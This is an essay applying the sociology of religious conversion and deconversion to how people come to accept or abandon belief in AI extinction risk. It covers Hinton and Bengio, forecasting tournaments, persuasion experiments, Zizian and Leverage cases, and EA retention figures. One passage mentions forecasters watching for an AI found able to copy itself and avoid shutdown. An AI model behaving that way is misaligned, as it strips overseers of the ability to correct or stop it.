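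Little else is known about how people joined. Brennan found no former members to ask and calls any account of the group's inner life speculative. The courts have also settled little. In California, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face trial over a 2022 attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, during which another member died. As of February 2026, the court had postponed their trial several times. Snyder is charged with murdering Lind in January 2025.

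Youngblut could face the death penalty in Vermont over the shooting of David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, days after Lind's death. She has pleaded not guilty. As of July, the judge had not set a deadline for pre-trial motions (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). In June, Pennsylvania charged Zajko over the 2022 killing of her parents, and a prosecutor said that authorities did not believe she had acted alone (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). Zajko had earlier denied any role. LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

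### How much the wider movement contributed

The contrast broadly supports the prediction about outside ties. Weakened ties are prominent in the accounts of Leverage and the Zizians, while the surveys show no sign that ordinary members have cut their outside ties. All seven conditions may well describe how people joined a few small groups, but most seem unnecessary for joining the movement around those groups.

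A critic could fairly say that this lets the movement off too lightly, because the small groups drew on its people and ideas. Payne reached Leverage through EA meetups and parties. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought that Yudkowsky's Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, because they seem to offer a secret of clear thinking and a part in saving the world. Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously and break with convention to act on them. People who fear that AI may soon kill everyone, but can't get one of the few jobs in AI safety, may join any project that appears to help. One interviewee thought that the early community had supported struggling newcomers better and later left them to anyone who offered help. Brennan was not sure, and remembered failures in the early years too.

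Much of this criticism seems right, but where the small groups found their recruits does not show that the wider movement recruits in the same way. Miss Lee's converts had learned from their upbringing to see religious meaning in events, but it would be odd to conclude from this that ordinary American churches worked like her sect. There are also few troubled groups compared with the thousands of people who answer the communities' surveys. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Testing that would require knowing how common such groups are in comparable communities, which Brennan could not learn from the interviews.

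The people who joined these groups also had to accept much more than AI extinction risk. Many rationalists already believed in that risk, and the belief did not require them to look for demons in a colleague's mind or to escalate every threat. Recruits from the rationalist community probably worried about AI before they joined, just as Miss Lee's converts already had a religious outlook. The cases that best fit the seven conditions are therefore mostly conversions to the groups' other beliefs and practices, and they reveal little about how anyone first came to believe that AI is dangerous.

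## Coming to accept AI extinction risk through argument

The 1965 model doesn't explain people like Max Nadeau, who worried about AI before he knew anyone working on the problem. In 1981, one of its authors helped to account for such cases.

### Six patterns of conversion

*Conversion motifs* (Lofland and Skonovd, 1981) distinguishes six patterns of conversion, partly by how much social pressure the person is under and whether they come to believe before or after they start taking part.

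| Motif | How the person converts | Social pressure | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Studies the ideas alone, through books, lectures or broadcasts | Little or none | Belief |
| Mystical | Has a sudden, overwhelming experience, such as a vision | Little or none | Belief |
| Experimental | Tries out the group's practices to see whether they work | Low | Participation |
| Affectional | Grows fond of members and comes to share their outlook | Moderate | Participation |
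| Revivalist | Is carried away by the emotion of a crowd | High | Participation |
| Coercive | Gives in to prolonged pressure and fear | High | Participation |

The affectional motif is the closest to the 1965 model, and the intellectual motif is nearly its opposite. An intellectual convert explores a world view in private, and nobody coaxes them to a meeting or notices if they lose interest. The process usually takes weeks or months and typically brings a feeling of illumination, as if scattered facts had fallen into place. The convert is fairly convinced before meeting any members and joins afterwards, if at all.

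Real cases will often be mixtures. Rambo (1989) recommends treating opposites such as sudden and gradual, or active and passive, as the ends of a continuum.

Private study of AI can mean following another person's argument or looking closely at what AI systems can do. The difference matters because some people who were not persuaded by the argument became concerned later, when they saw what the systems could do.

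### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks that helped make today's AI possible. In 2023 both said they had changed their minds about where that work was leading.

Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had previously worried only about AI's uses, such as autonomous weapons and fake news. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, a Spectator interview with Ben Lazarus, he said he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence. He also said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the machines that imitated them.

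Hinton gave two reasons for the change. One was PaLM, a Google language model that shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. The other was his own research on designing language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power. In an answer quoted on *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes about him, he recalled that this work made him appreciate the advantage of being digital. Thousands of machines can run exactly the same network, learn from different data and share the results, while people have to share what they know by talking, which is far slower. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than ours, and that if so it would replace us.

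The dates of Hinton's public statements may not show when he changed his mind. When CBS News asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By May he was speaking of "a significant chance". In between he had left Google, partly because of his age, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation inevitably censors themselves, so he may already have believed in March what he said in May.

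None of these reasons involves a friend who was worried about AI, or any contact with the rationalist or effective altruist communities.

### Yoshua Bengio

In 2019, Bengio reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that superhuman machines would be dangerous if their goals differed from ours. Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and carried on with his own work.

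When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, although he suspected that its makers had done little more than add computing power and data. He had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap with human reasoning. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. That spring he signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

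Bengio did know people who were worried. His essay thanks David Krueger, who had earned his doctorate at Bengio's institute in Montreal and co-written a long paper in 2020 on AI and human existential safety. But Bengio had known Krueger and been familiar with Russell's argument for years without changing course, and the new factor in the winter of 2022 was ChatGPT.

The change was also unwelcome to Bengio. TIME reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to it, emotionally as well as intellectually. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. He had built his career and identity on the idea that his research did good, so most of the pressure on him was to keep his old opinion.

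Both men fit the intellectual motif in that each seems to have reached the belief before taking part in any campaign. They fit it less well in that neither credited a book or essay with changing his mind, and Russell's book had not been enough to persuade Bengio. Both had mostly studied AI systems instead. Alternation describes the change better than conversion because their outlook on science stayed the same, though Bengio went further than most in coming to question the value of his life's work.

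Bengio wrote within months of these events, but he could still have reconstructed some of his account in hindsight. He says that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way", a judgement he could make only after changing his mind. Readers can check the 2019 review and the signature on the letter, but not how he felt about them.

Hinton and Bengio are also well-known examples because they changed their minds. LeCun saw the same systems and still dismissed the danger, so impressive new models alone were not enough to persuade every expert.

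### Forecasters who argued for months

To find out how often argument persuades people, researchers need to start with people who disagree and count how many change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. In the tournament, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, forecast threats to humanity. They explained their reasoning to one another in teams and could earn money for persuasive explanations.

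According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast, and felt no connection with their teammates, who were "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss disagreements in depth. The tournament was therefore close to a test of argument without friendship, which the intellectual motif requires. Argument had very little effect, though exchanging hasty notes with strangers is also a poor way to argue.

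Selection also limits what the result shows. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may have been persuaded before the tournament, by the arguments or by people they met at meetups, in which case the tournament could not have measured the change. One reader noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

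Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. Participants could look for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them any time soon. In support of this, the researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

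The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with only 22 people, who concentrated on AI and could talk by video. Eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were concerned that it would, and were experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

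The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group moved by about a fifth of its original estimate. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

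The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest candidates was a finding that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group. Sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected to respond to real demonstrations of this kind. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

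Both groups also cared a great deal about whether their peers would change their minds. Lofland and Stark might have seen this as proof that people adopt their friends' opinions. But the groups could equally have been reasoning sensibly, since a well-informed colleague who changes position has probably learned something.

With eleven people on each side, two or three could shift a median considerably. Still, the result is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

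### Interviews, short texts and a public lecture

Argument seems to have had more effect in private conversation. In February and March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Gates had picked 92 of them at random from people with submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, so they were probably more typical of their field than volunteers for a forecasting tournament. Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent had done something new at work because of it.

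These figures do not show that half the researchers became worried about extinction, because someone who had grown more interested in the question, or more sceptical, could also report a lasting effect. The study had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer who had given them so much attention. Strangely, none of those who took action at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

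An interviewer, unlike an essay, can respond to a person's particular doubts, and experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that this helps change minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier work in which a chatbot answered each believer's own reasons with evidence, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The chatbot had an easier task than anyone arguing about AI, because it could cite facts about past events.

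Short written arguments had little effect in a 2024 poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed members of the American public arguments for AI risk and asked how compelling they were and whether they changed the reader's estimate of the danger. In a version without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3 per cent. Readers gave every argument, including a control, a mean rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use, raised estimates least.

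Grace called the poll small and scrappy, and its results depended partly on whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box. The effect of question format was far larger in the public survey attached to the 2022 tournament, where estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Because the form of the question can matter that much, a shift of a point or so means little.

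The newest experiment took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

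The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the effect, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved only to the next one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Gates found weak evidence of the same pattern in interviews with AI researchers, which may have been more likely to have a lasting effect on those new to the subject. If the arguments influence people most on first hearing, that would help explain why forecasters who had already studied them hardly changed their estimates.

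The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question. They answered again in the same room immediately after the talk, and nobody checked later whether the change had lasted. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, and there was no comparison group. Still, the study shows that an hour of argument from a stranger can raise some people's estimates, at least briefly, without friendship or group membership.

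### Opinions that moved without a debate

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom it regularly questions without trying to persuade them. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, and technologies comparable to the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. Among the public it rose by only 0.07.

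AI systems improved quickly during those nine months, and earlier progress had already surprised forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it reached that level that month. The panel had no comparison group shielded from the news, but events during the nine months are the obvious explanation for the rise.

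People can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill everyone. About 70 per cent of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. However, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. By their own estimates, these experts should become much more worried if they see rapid progress.

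Argument and events may therefore work together. Bengio had learned from Russell's book why superhuman AI might be dangerous, and ChatGPT convinced him that it might be near. If researchers had tested him a month after he read the book, they would have recorded almost no effect. Persuasion experiments that last an hour or eight weeks are badly suited to detecting arguments that persuade people only years later, after a new technology appears.

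This describes the sceptical forecasters less well. Their median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They still thought extinction by then very unlikely, partly because they assumed the world usually changes slowly. More capable models may therefore do little to change their minds unless the models also behave dangerously.

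Friendship cannot explain all of these changes of mind either. Soares's listeners did not need to befriend him to be persuaded, and Bengio had known worried colleagues for years before he agreed with them. Surveys of effective altruists show that personal contact matters for getting involved, but getting involved is a larger step than accepting an estimate of the risk.

Yet people rely partly on others to interpret events. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) noted that the few public surveys that repeated questions over time had found growing concern about AI's risks. In YouGov's polling, however, concern grew among American liberals but not conservatives, even though both groups lived through the same releases of new models. Their politics may have determined whose warnings they trusted, even if they had never met anyone who works on AI safety.

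## What deconversion is, and the ways people leave groups

People who come to believe that AI poses an extinction risk sometimes stop believing it, and people who join a community sometimes drift away. Researchers of religion have studied such changes for a much shorter time than conversion. Much of the early work dates from the 1980s and concerns people who had left controversial new religions. Researchers used many names for the subject, including apostasy, defection and falling from the faith. In *The Variety of Deconversion Experiences*, Streib and Keller (2004) tried to settle what "deconversion" should mean.

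### Barbour's four marks and a fifth criterion

Streib and Keller started from *Versions of Deconversion*, a 1994 book in which John Barbour examined the autobiographies of theologians, philosophers and other writers who had lost their faith. Barbour found four features in most of these stories. The writers doubted or denied the truth of a system of beliefs, rejected the group's way of life on moral grounds, suffered grief, guilt, loneliness or despair, and left the community. People who publish a book about losing their faith have probably thought about it harder than most, so intellectual doubt may be more prominent in Barbour's sample than among leavers in general.

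None of the four marks covers religious experience, one of the sociologist Charles Glock's five dimensions of religion. Streib and Keller therefore added the loss of specific religious experiences and proposed five criteria for recognising a deconversion story. In *Deconversion*, Streib (2012) describes the definition as polythetic, meaning that a story must match enough of the criteria but need not match them all.

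Kent (2017), in *Scientology's Celebrity Apostates*, uses almost the same definition, partly because it works whether or not Scientology is a religion. Kent thinks it also fits groups with secular beliefs. Some of the criteria fit AI extinction risk much better than others.

Intellectual doubt is the easiest to apply to AI risk communities, but belief in AI extinction risk comes in degrees. A woman who once put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent might lower her estimate to 10 per cent after watching companies correct several dangerous faults. She would still think the risk is real and serious. Streib and Keller count heresy as part of deconversion, but rationalists expect one another to revise their probabilities, so her friends might congratulate her. If her estimate fell to one in a million, she would clearly have lost the belief, but nobody has said how far it must fall before it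 counts as deconversion.

Moral criticism is also easy to apply to AI risk communities, but it doesn't reliably show that a member has lost the belief. One member may come to think it wrong to spend money on the distant future while children die of malaria. Another may think it wrong that the community sends talented people to work for AI companies, perhaps because he expects those companies to kill everyone.

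Emotional suffering, the third of Barbour's marks, may take a different form in people who leave AI risk communities. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* found that anxiety was highest at the start, when teenagers feared divine punishment, rejection by other people and the loss of a spiritual foundation. It later gave way to indifference, and teenagers for whom religion had not been central showed no such effect. Someone who stops believing in AI extinction risk has no punishment to fear for it and loses a reason to be afraid, so they could well feel relieved. Losing friends, a job or a sense of purpose would still hurt. The professor who accepted the risk while working on medical imaging would lose none of these, but a man who lives in a rationalist house and works for an AI safety organisation could lose all three.

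Disaffiliation is hard to apply to the AI risk communities because they have few formal memberships to resign. Streib faced the same difficulty with Islam, and counts complete withdrawal from participation as disaffiliation even without a formal end to membership. That rule works for someone who used to attend a weekly meetup, but less well for the LessWrong users who consider themselves members and have never been to one. If they stop reading the site, nobody else will notice, and they may not be able to say when they left.

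The loss of religious experience mostly does not translate to AI risk communities. Streib and Keller include in it the loss of the experience of God, of meaning and purpose, and of trust and fear. Believing that AI might cause extinction offers nothing like a felt presence in prayer. It can give people a purpose, as it did for Mike Blume, who got out of bed for the sake of the observable universe. But a campaigner whose party collapses also loses a purpose, so loss of purpose does not identify a specific experience, and it overlaps with emotional suffering. It is better to look for a loss of purpose only in people who had organised their lives around the risk, and to treat its absence in anyone else as no evidence for or against deconversion.

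### Leaving as a process

The five criteria do not give an order of events. Helen Rose Ebaugh, a sociologist and former nun, proposed an order in *Becoming an Ex* (1988), which compared exits from many kinds of role. *Handbook of Leaving Religion* (Enstedt, Larsson and Mantsinen, 2020) describes four stages: doubting, seeking alternatives, reaching a turning point and building an identity as an ex-member.

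Suppose a policy researcher at an AI safety organisation gets a new director, who cancels her project, and she begins to doubt whether her work is useful. According to Ebaugh, doubts usually start with a change in circumstances like this one. She looks at jobs in public health, and finding some she would enjoy strengthens her doubts. Then she gets an offer and decides to take it. In Ebaugh's account, a turning point like this relieves the discomfort of acting against one's doubts, provides an occasion to tell other people, and prompts the leaver to gather what she needs to go. Finally, the researcher has to work out how to present herself as someone who used to work on AI safety, and an ex-member's identity is unusual because it depends on who the person used to be.

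Her colleagues change too. They stop sending her drafts and expecting her at the Friday discussion, and each missed invitation makes the next one less likely. Ebaugh called this mutual disengagement.

The researcher could go through all four stages without changing her mind about extinction, so Ebaugh's model describes leaving a role better than it describes losing a belief. Ebaugh based it on people who had already left, so it cannot show how many others have doubts, look at different jobs and stay. Leaving can also be temporary. Research on Mormons found that some who had left as young adults returned when they started a family.

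Scholars disagree about how much intellectual doubt contributes to people leaving. The sociologist Colin Campbell argued in 1971 that people abandon religion far more through moral outrage than through rational persuasion. The Mormon research likewise found that doctrine was rarely a significant problem before people dropped out. But a 1977 study of American students by David Caplovitz and Fred Sherrow found that religious belief was the most important factor. Loss of belief was also among the main reasons Americans gave in a large Pew Forum survey. Part of the disagreement may come from the groups studied, since Caplovitz and Sherrow found that the most intellectual students were the most likely to question articles of faith. AI risk communities have many intellectual members. These members also have a strong reason to say that an argument persuaded them to leave, because their friends respect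 that kind of reason.

Stuart Wright studied departures from more demanding groups in the 1980s. In Kent's summary, five things can start a departure. Members may become less isolated from the rest of society. Two members may grow so close that the group is no longer their main attachment. A sense of emergency may fade, after which members are less willing to let the group examine their private lives. The group may fail to meet members' emotional needs, or members may begin to question the leaders' morals.

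The sense of emergency applies most obviously to AI. A small group that expects superhuman AI within three years can justify almost any demand on its members, and every impressive new model renews the justification. Wright's account suggests that members would begin to resent these demands if several quiet years followed. An EA group that meets for dinner once a month has no such hold on its members. They were never isolated, and nobody in the group objects to romantic relationships between them. They might still leave because of unmet needs or doubts about leaders, but people also leave ordinary jobs for those reasons.

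Kent describes how scrutiny mattered a great deal in the novelist William Burroughs's departure from Scientology. Burroughs found auditing, Scientology's counselling technique, more effective than psychoanalysis. But he hated Scientology's security checks, in which members answered intimate questions while attached to a crude lie detector. He stopped his training in 1968 but kept experimenting with the techniques by himself. Even when he attacked the organisation in print in 1970, he called some of the techniques "highly valuable".

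### Is leaving joining run backwards?

Friends, weak outside ties and daily contact may draw people into a group, but the evidence only partly supports the idea that people leave when those conditions reverse.

Weakened bonds with members seem to make leaving easier, and Kent's review of the research names them as one of the three likely reasons for deconversion, along with intellectual and moral doubt. But friendships can outlast the belief they helped to produce. A man who joined because of his friends may keep seeing them for years after he has stopped worrying about AI. Wright noticed that a close bond between members can also work against the group. Two committed members who marry, for example, may prefer an evening at home to another meeting.

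In high-demand groups, the role of outside ties in leaving is closer to a true reversal of their role in joining. Miss Lee's converts had few people to hold them back, and the departures Wright studied began as members became less isolated. But the person who leaves is in a worse position than the person who joined, because someone who moved across the country, took a job with the group and lost touch with old friends cannot get those friends back by changing his mind. The people who found themselves helpless after leaving Leverage had this problem. Ordinary members who kept their outside friends have no such loss to reverse, so this condition explains neither their joining nor their leaving.

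Reduced contact often comes before departure, as members of Nichiren Shoshu expected. In the Mormon research, people went through a long period of disengagement before they left. As with joining, cause is hard to separate from definition, because going to fewer meetings is already a way of leaving. A better test would use people who lost contact for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's new job in a town with no EA group. If many of them gave up the belief within a few years, contact had probably been sustaining it.

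Leaving also differs from conversion in where it leads, since a leaver may have no new view of the world to adopt. According to Bielefeld University's *Deconversion*, a German and American project surveyed 129 leavers and 1,067 members of religious groups between 2002 and 2005. Of the leavers, 66 per cent in the United States and 59 per cent in Germany had joined no new religious organisation. Many of these people had not become secular:

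| What unaffiliated leavers did next | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to live without religion | 36% | 59% |
| Continued to practise in private | 40% | 38% |
| Felt drawn to new religious ideas without joining anything | 24% | 3% |

The researchers sought out people who had left particular kinds of group, so these shares do not describe everyone who leaves a religion. They do show that leaving is weak evidence of lost belief. Other people leave for something stricter, which Streib calls an oppositional exit. An example would be a rationalist who abandoned the wider community for a small group with stranger demands. A study of the community would count this person as leaving, while a study of the small group would count them as joining.

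### Measuring people before and after they leave

The original Bielefeld study questioned leavers only after they had left, so it had the same weakness as studies of converts' testimonies. German leavers scored lower than members on self-acceptance, emotional stability and positive relations with others. The researchers took this as a sign of a mild crisis but could not tell whether leaving had caused it.

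They tried to follow people over time, but at first had limited success, re-interviewing only 53 participants ten years later. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) drew on a much larger collection of surveys from Germany and the United States, covering 4,451 people over two decades, 502 of whom were surveyed more than once. It compared people who said they had deconverted from the religion they grew up in with people who said they had stayed, using measurements taken about eight years before and eight years after that report. It examined many possible predictors and outcomes at once, including personality, well-being and several kinds of religious belief.

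The strongest predictors of deconversion were low belief in the truth of one's own religion's texts and teachings, and rating oneself as less religious. People who later left were therefore already less religious years earlier. High openness to experience, low extraversion and weak positive relations with others also predicted deconversion. Afterwards, deconverts were less extraverted and had a greater need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking).

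The result for positive relations changes how to read the original study, because if weak relationships came first, leaving need not have caused them. The Bielefeld researchers now suggest that low well-being may have existed long before the deconversion. Streib and Chen (2024), in *Predicting deconversion*, had already found that weak relations with others, little purpose in life and low self-acceptance predicted leaving. That analysis came from the same research programme, so it is not independent confirmation. With so many variables tested, a few associations probably also arose by chance.

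The positive relations scale measures a person's relationships in general and does not distinguish friends in the congregation from friends outside it, so a low score is not necessarily the reverse of the affective bond. Someone with few close relationships has less to keep them in a religion, and may also have less to keep them from joining one.

Openness raises a similar problem in applying these results to AI risk. People who take the Giving What We Can pledge already tend to be open-minded. Openness may predict changing one's world view in any direction, and it might not help much to distinguish leavers from stayers in a community where nearly everyone is very open.

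A larger obstacle is that Chen and Streib studied people who had left the religion of their childhood, and hardly anyone grew up in an AI risk community. In one common kind of exit, which the Bielefeld researchers call "Pursuit of Autonomy", a teenager or young adult finds the family's religion constricting and breaks away, which is partly just growing up. A closer match for AI risk is the type they call "Barred from Paradise", in which people converted to a demanding group in adolescence or early adulthood and left it later, sometimes after decades, feeling disappointed or deceived. The finding about earlier belief seems the most likely to carry over. Researchers could test it by asking new members of AI risk communities to estimate the danger, then checking eight years later whether those with the lowest estimates were the most likely to have left.

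People who leave a group may keep some of its habits and beliefs. A researcher interviewed by Religion News Service called this "residue" in people who had left religion. They gave more money than people who had never been religious, were more willing to volunteer, and were more likely to believe in hell, even when they called themselves atheists. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and Streib saw signs of residue but thought that a longer drift towards religious irrelevance overrode them. Former effective altruists may also keep comparing charities by cost-effectiveness, at least for a time, though they may have had this habit before they joined.

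### Defectors, whistleblowers and apostates

What people say in public after leaving a group depends partly on the group's reputation. In 1998 the sociologist David Bromley distinguished three exit roles and linked each to a kind of organisation. In Streib and Keller's summary, defectors leave "allegiant" organisations, such as mainline churches, which society trusts. Whistleblowers leave "contestant" organisations, whose standing is less secure; Streib and Keller's examples are Pentecostal and charismatic churches. Apostates leave "subversive" organisations, such as new religious movements that the public regards as dangerous.

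The sociologist Massimo Introvigne quotes Bromley's definitions of two of these roles. A defector negotiates an exit with the organisation's authorities, who permit and manage it, and both sides agree that the problem lay mainly with the defector. An apostate, in Bromley's narrow sense, tells a story of capture and escape that presents the organisation as essentially evil. Apostates often join a coalition of its opponents, who give them ready explanations such as brainwashing. The whistleblower falls between the two and takes specific accusations of wrongdoing to an outside body with the power to act.

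An AI safety fellow who tells her director that she cannot cope with the work, and agrees on a tactful announcement, is close to a defector. An engineer who reports a company to a regulator for concealing a failed safety test is a whistleblower. Someone who escapes from a small, isolated group and tells journalists that its leader controlled her mind is an apostate. Her story may be entirely true, since Bromley's categories describe only the role a leaver plays. Whether to believe leavers' accounts is a separate dispute.

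None of the three roles describes a person who just loses interest. Introvigne adds the ordinary leave-taker, who has mixed feelings about the group and sees no need to explain leaving. In 1999 he sent anonymous questionnaires to former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric movement in France. Of the 120 who replied, he classed 71.6 per cent as ordinary leave-takers, 16.7 per cent as defectors and 11.7 per cent as apostates. Introvigne is a partisan in the dispute over former members, and people with strong feelings may have been either more or less likely to reply than others. But people quietly leave even groups with very bad reputations. According to Kent, the comedian Jerry Seinfeld took Scientology courses early in his career, moved on, and still praises what they taught him about communication.

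Organisations therefore make some leaving roles easier to take, but they don't determine which one a person takes. Effective altruism has no authority whose permission members need to leave, and most people who stop attending a local group have little to tell a reporter. Under Bromley's scheme, we would expect many ordinary leave-takers from the broad communities and most of the apostates from the few small groups that outsiders consider sinister.

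### Belief and membership

Losing a belief and leaving a group are different events, and religious research has examples of each without the other. Enstedt and colleagues cite a study of gay and other non-heterosexual Christians who left their churches to keep their faith intact. The sociologist Eileen Barker described members of new religions who, after a period of commitment, came to disagree with some of the teaching and considered leaving, but settled for a place at the edge of the group. They were put off leaving partly by what the public expects an apostate to be and say. Streib and Keller suggest calling this a partial deconversion.

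Crossing belief with membership gives four possibilities for AI risk communities. Commitment can vary separately in each of them.

| | Membership kept | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief kept** | A programmer thinks AI may well kill everyone and goes to the rationalist meetup every week. | A teacher is as worried about AI as ever, but has stopped seeing her EA group because she thinks it is too friendly with AI companies. |
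| **Belief lost** | An organiser no longer expects AI to cause extinction, but still hosts the monthly dinner because his friends come. | An analyst decides that the danger was exaggerated, stops going to meetings and loses touch with the people he met there. |

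## How many people leave effective altruism, and the reasons given

Nobody has counted how many people belong in each of these four groups. The existing figures come almost entirely from effective altruism and record whether people still answer a survey, keep a pledge or hold a certain kind of job. If the worried teacher and the unconvinced analyst both stopped answering the EA Survey, researchers would count both departures the same way.

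### Surveys, guest lists and staff pages

The broadest estimate comes from the EA Survey of 2018. About 1,500 people had taken the survey in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined the movement in 2014 or earlier. The ratio suggests that roughly 60 per cent of members were still involved after four years.

Both surveys missed people, though. People who joined in 2012 but answered only the second survey make retention look higher than it was, while those who are still involved but have tired of surveys make it look lower. One reader thought the second error was probably larger, since a survey becomes more tedious each time, but nobody has measured either.

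The same researchers also tried to follow individuals by email address. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16 per cent gave the same one in 2017 and 15 per cent in 2018. If people had been leaving steadily, the share should have fallen by more than one point between 2017 and 2018. It seems more likely that a small core reliably fills in the survey with the same address, while others change address, leave the box blank or skip a year. The researcher who made both estimates trusted the 60 per cent figure more.

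In 2020 Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, combined the survey result with several smaller samples. The most useful was the guest list of a weekend retreat in 2014. Todd and his colleagues counted about ten of the 69 people on it as having dropped out by 2020, including only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. Todd counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped engaging with the community and had also stopped working on anything it considers high-impact, so someone who avoids every EA event but still works on AI safety would not count.

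Todd estimated that about 10 per cent of the roughly 500 most engaged and socially integrated members would drop out or become less involved over five years. He estimated 20 per cent for the 2,000 most engaged members, 30 per cent for keen people with few ties to other members, and 40 per cent for people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge but were not otherwise involved.

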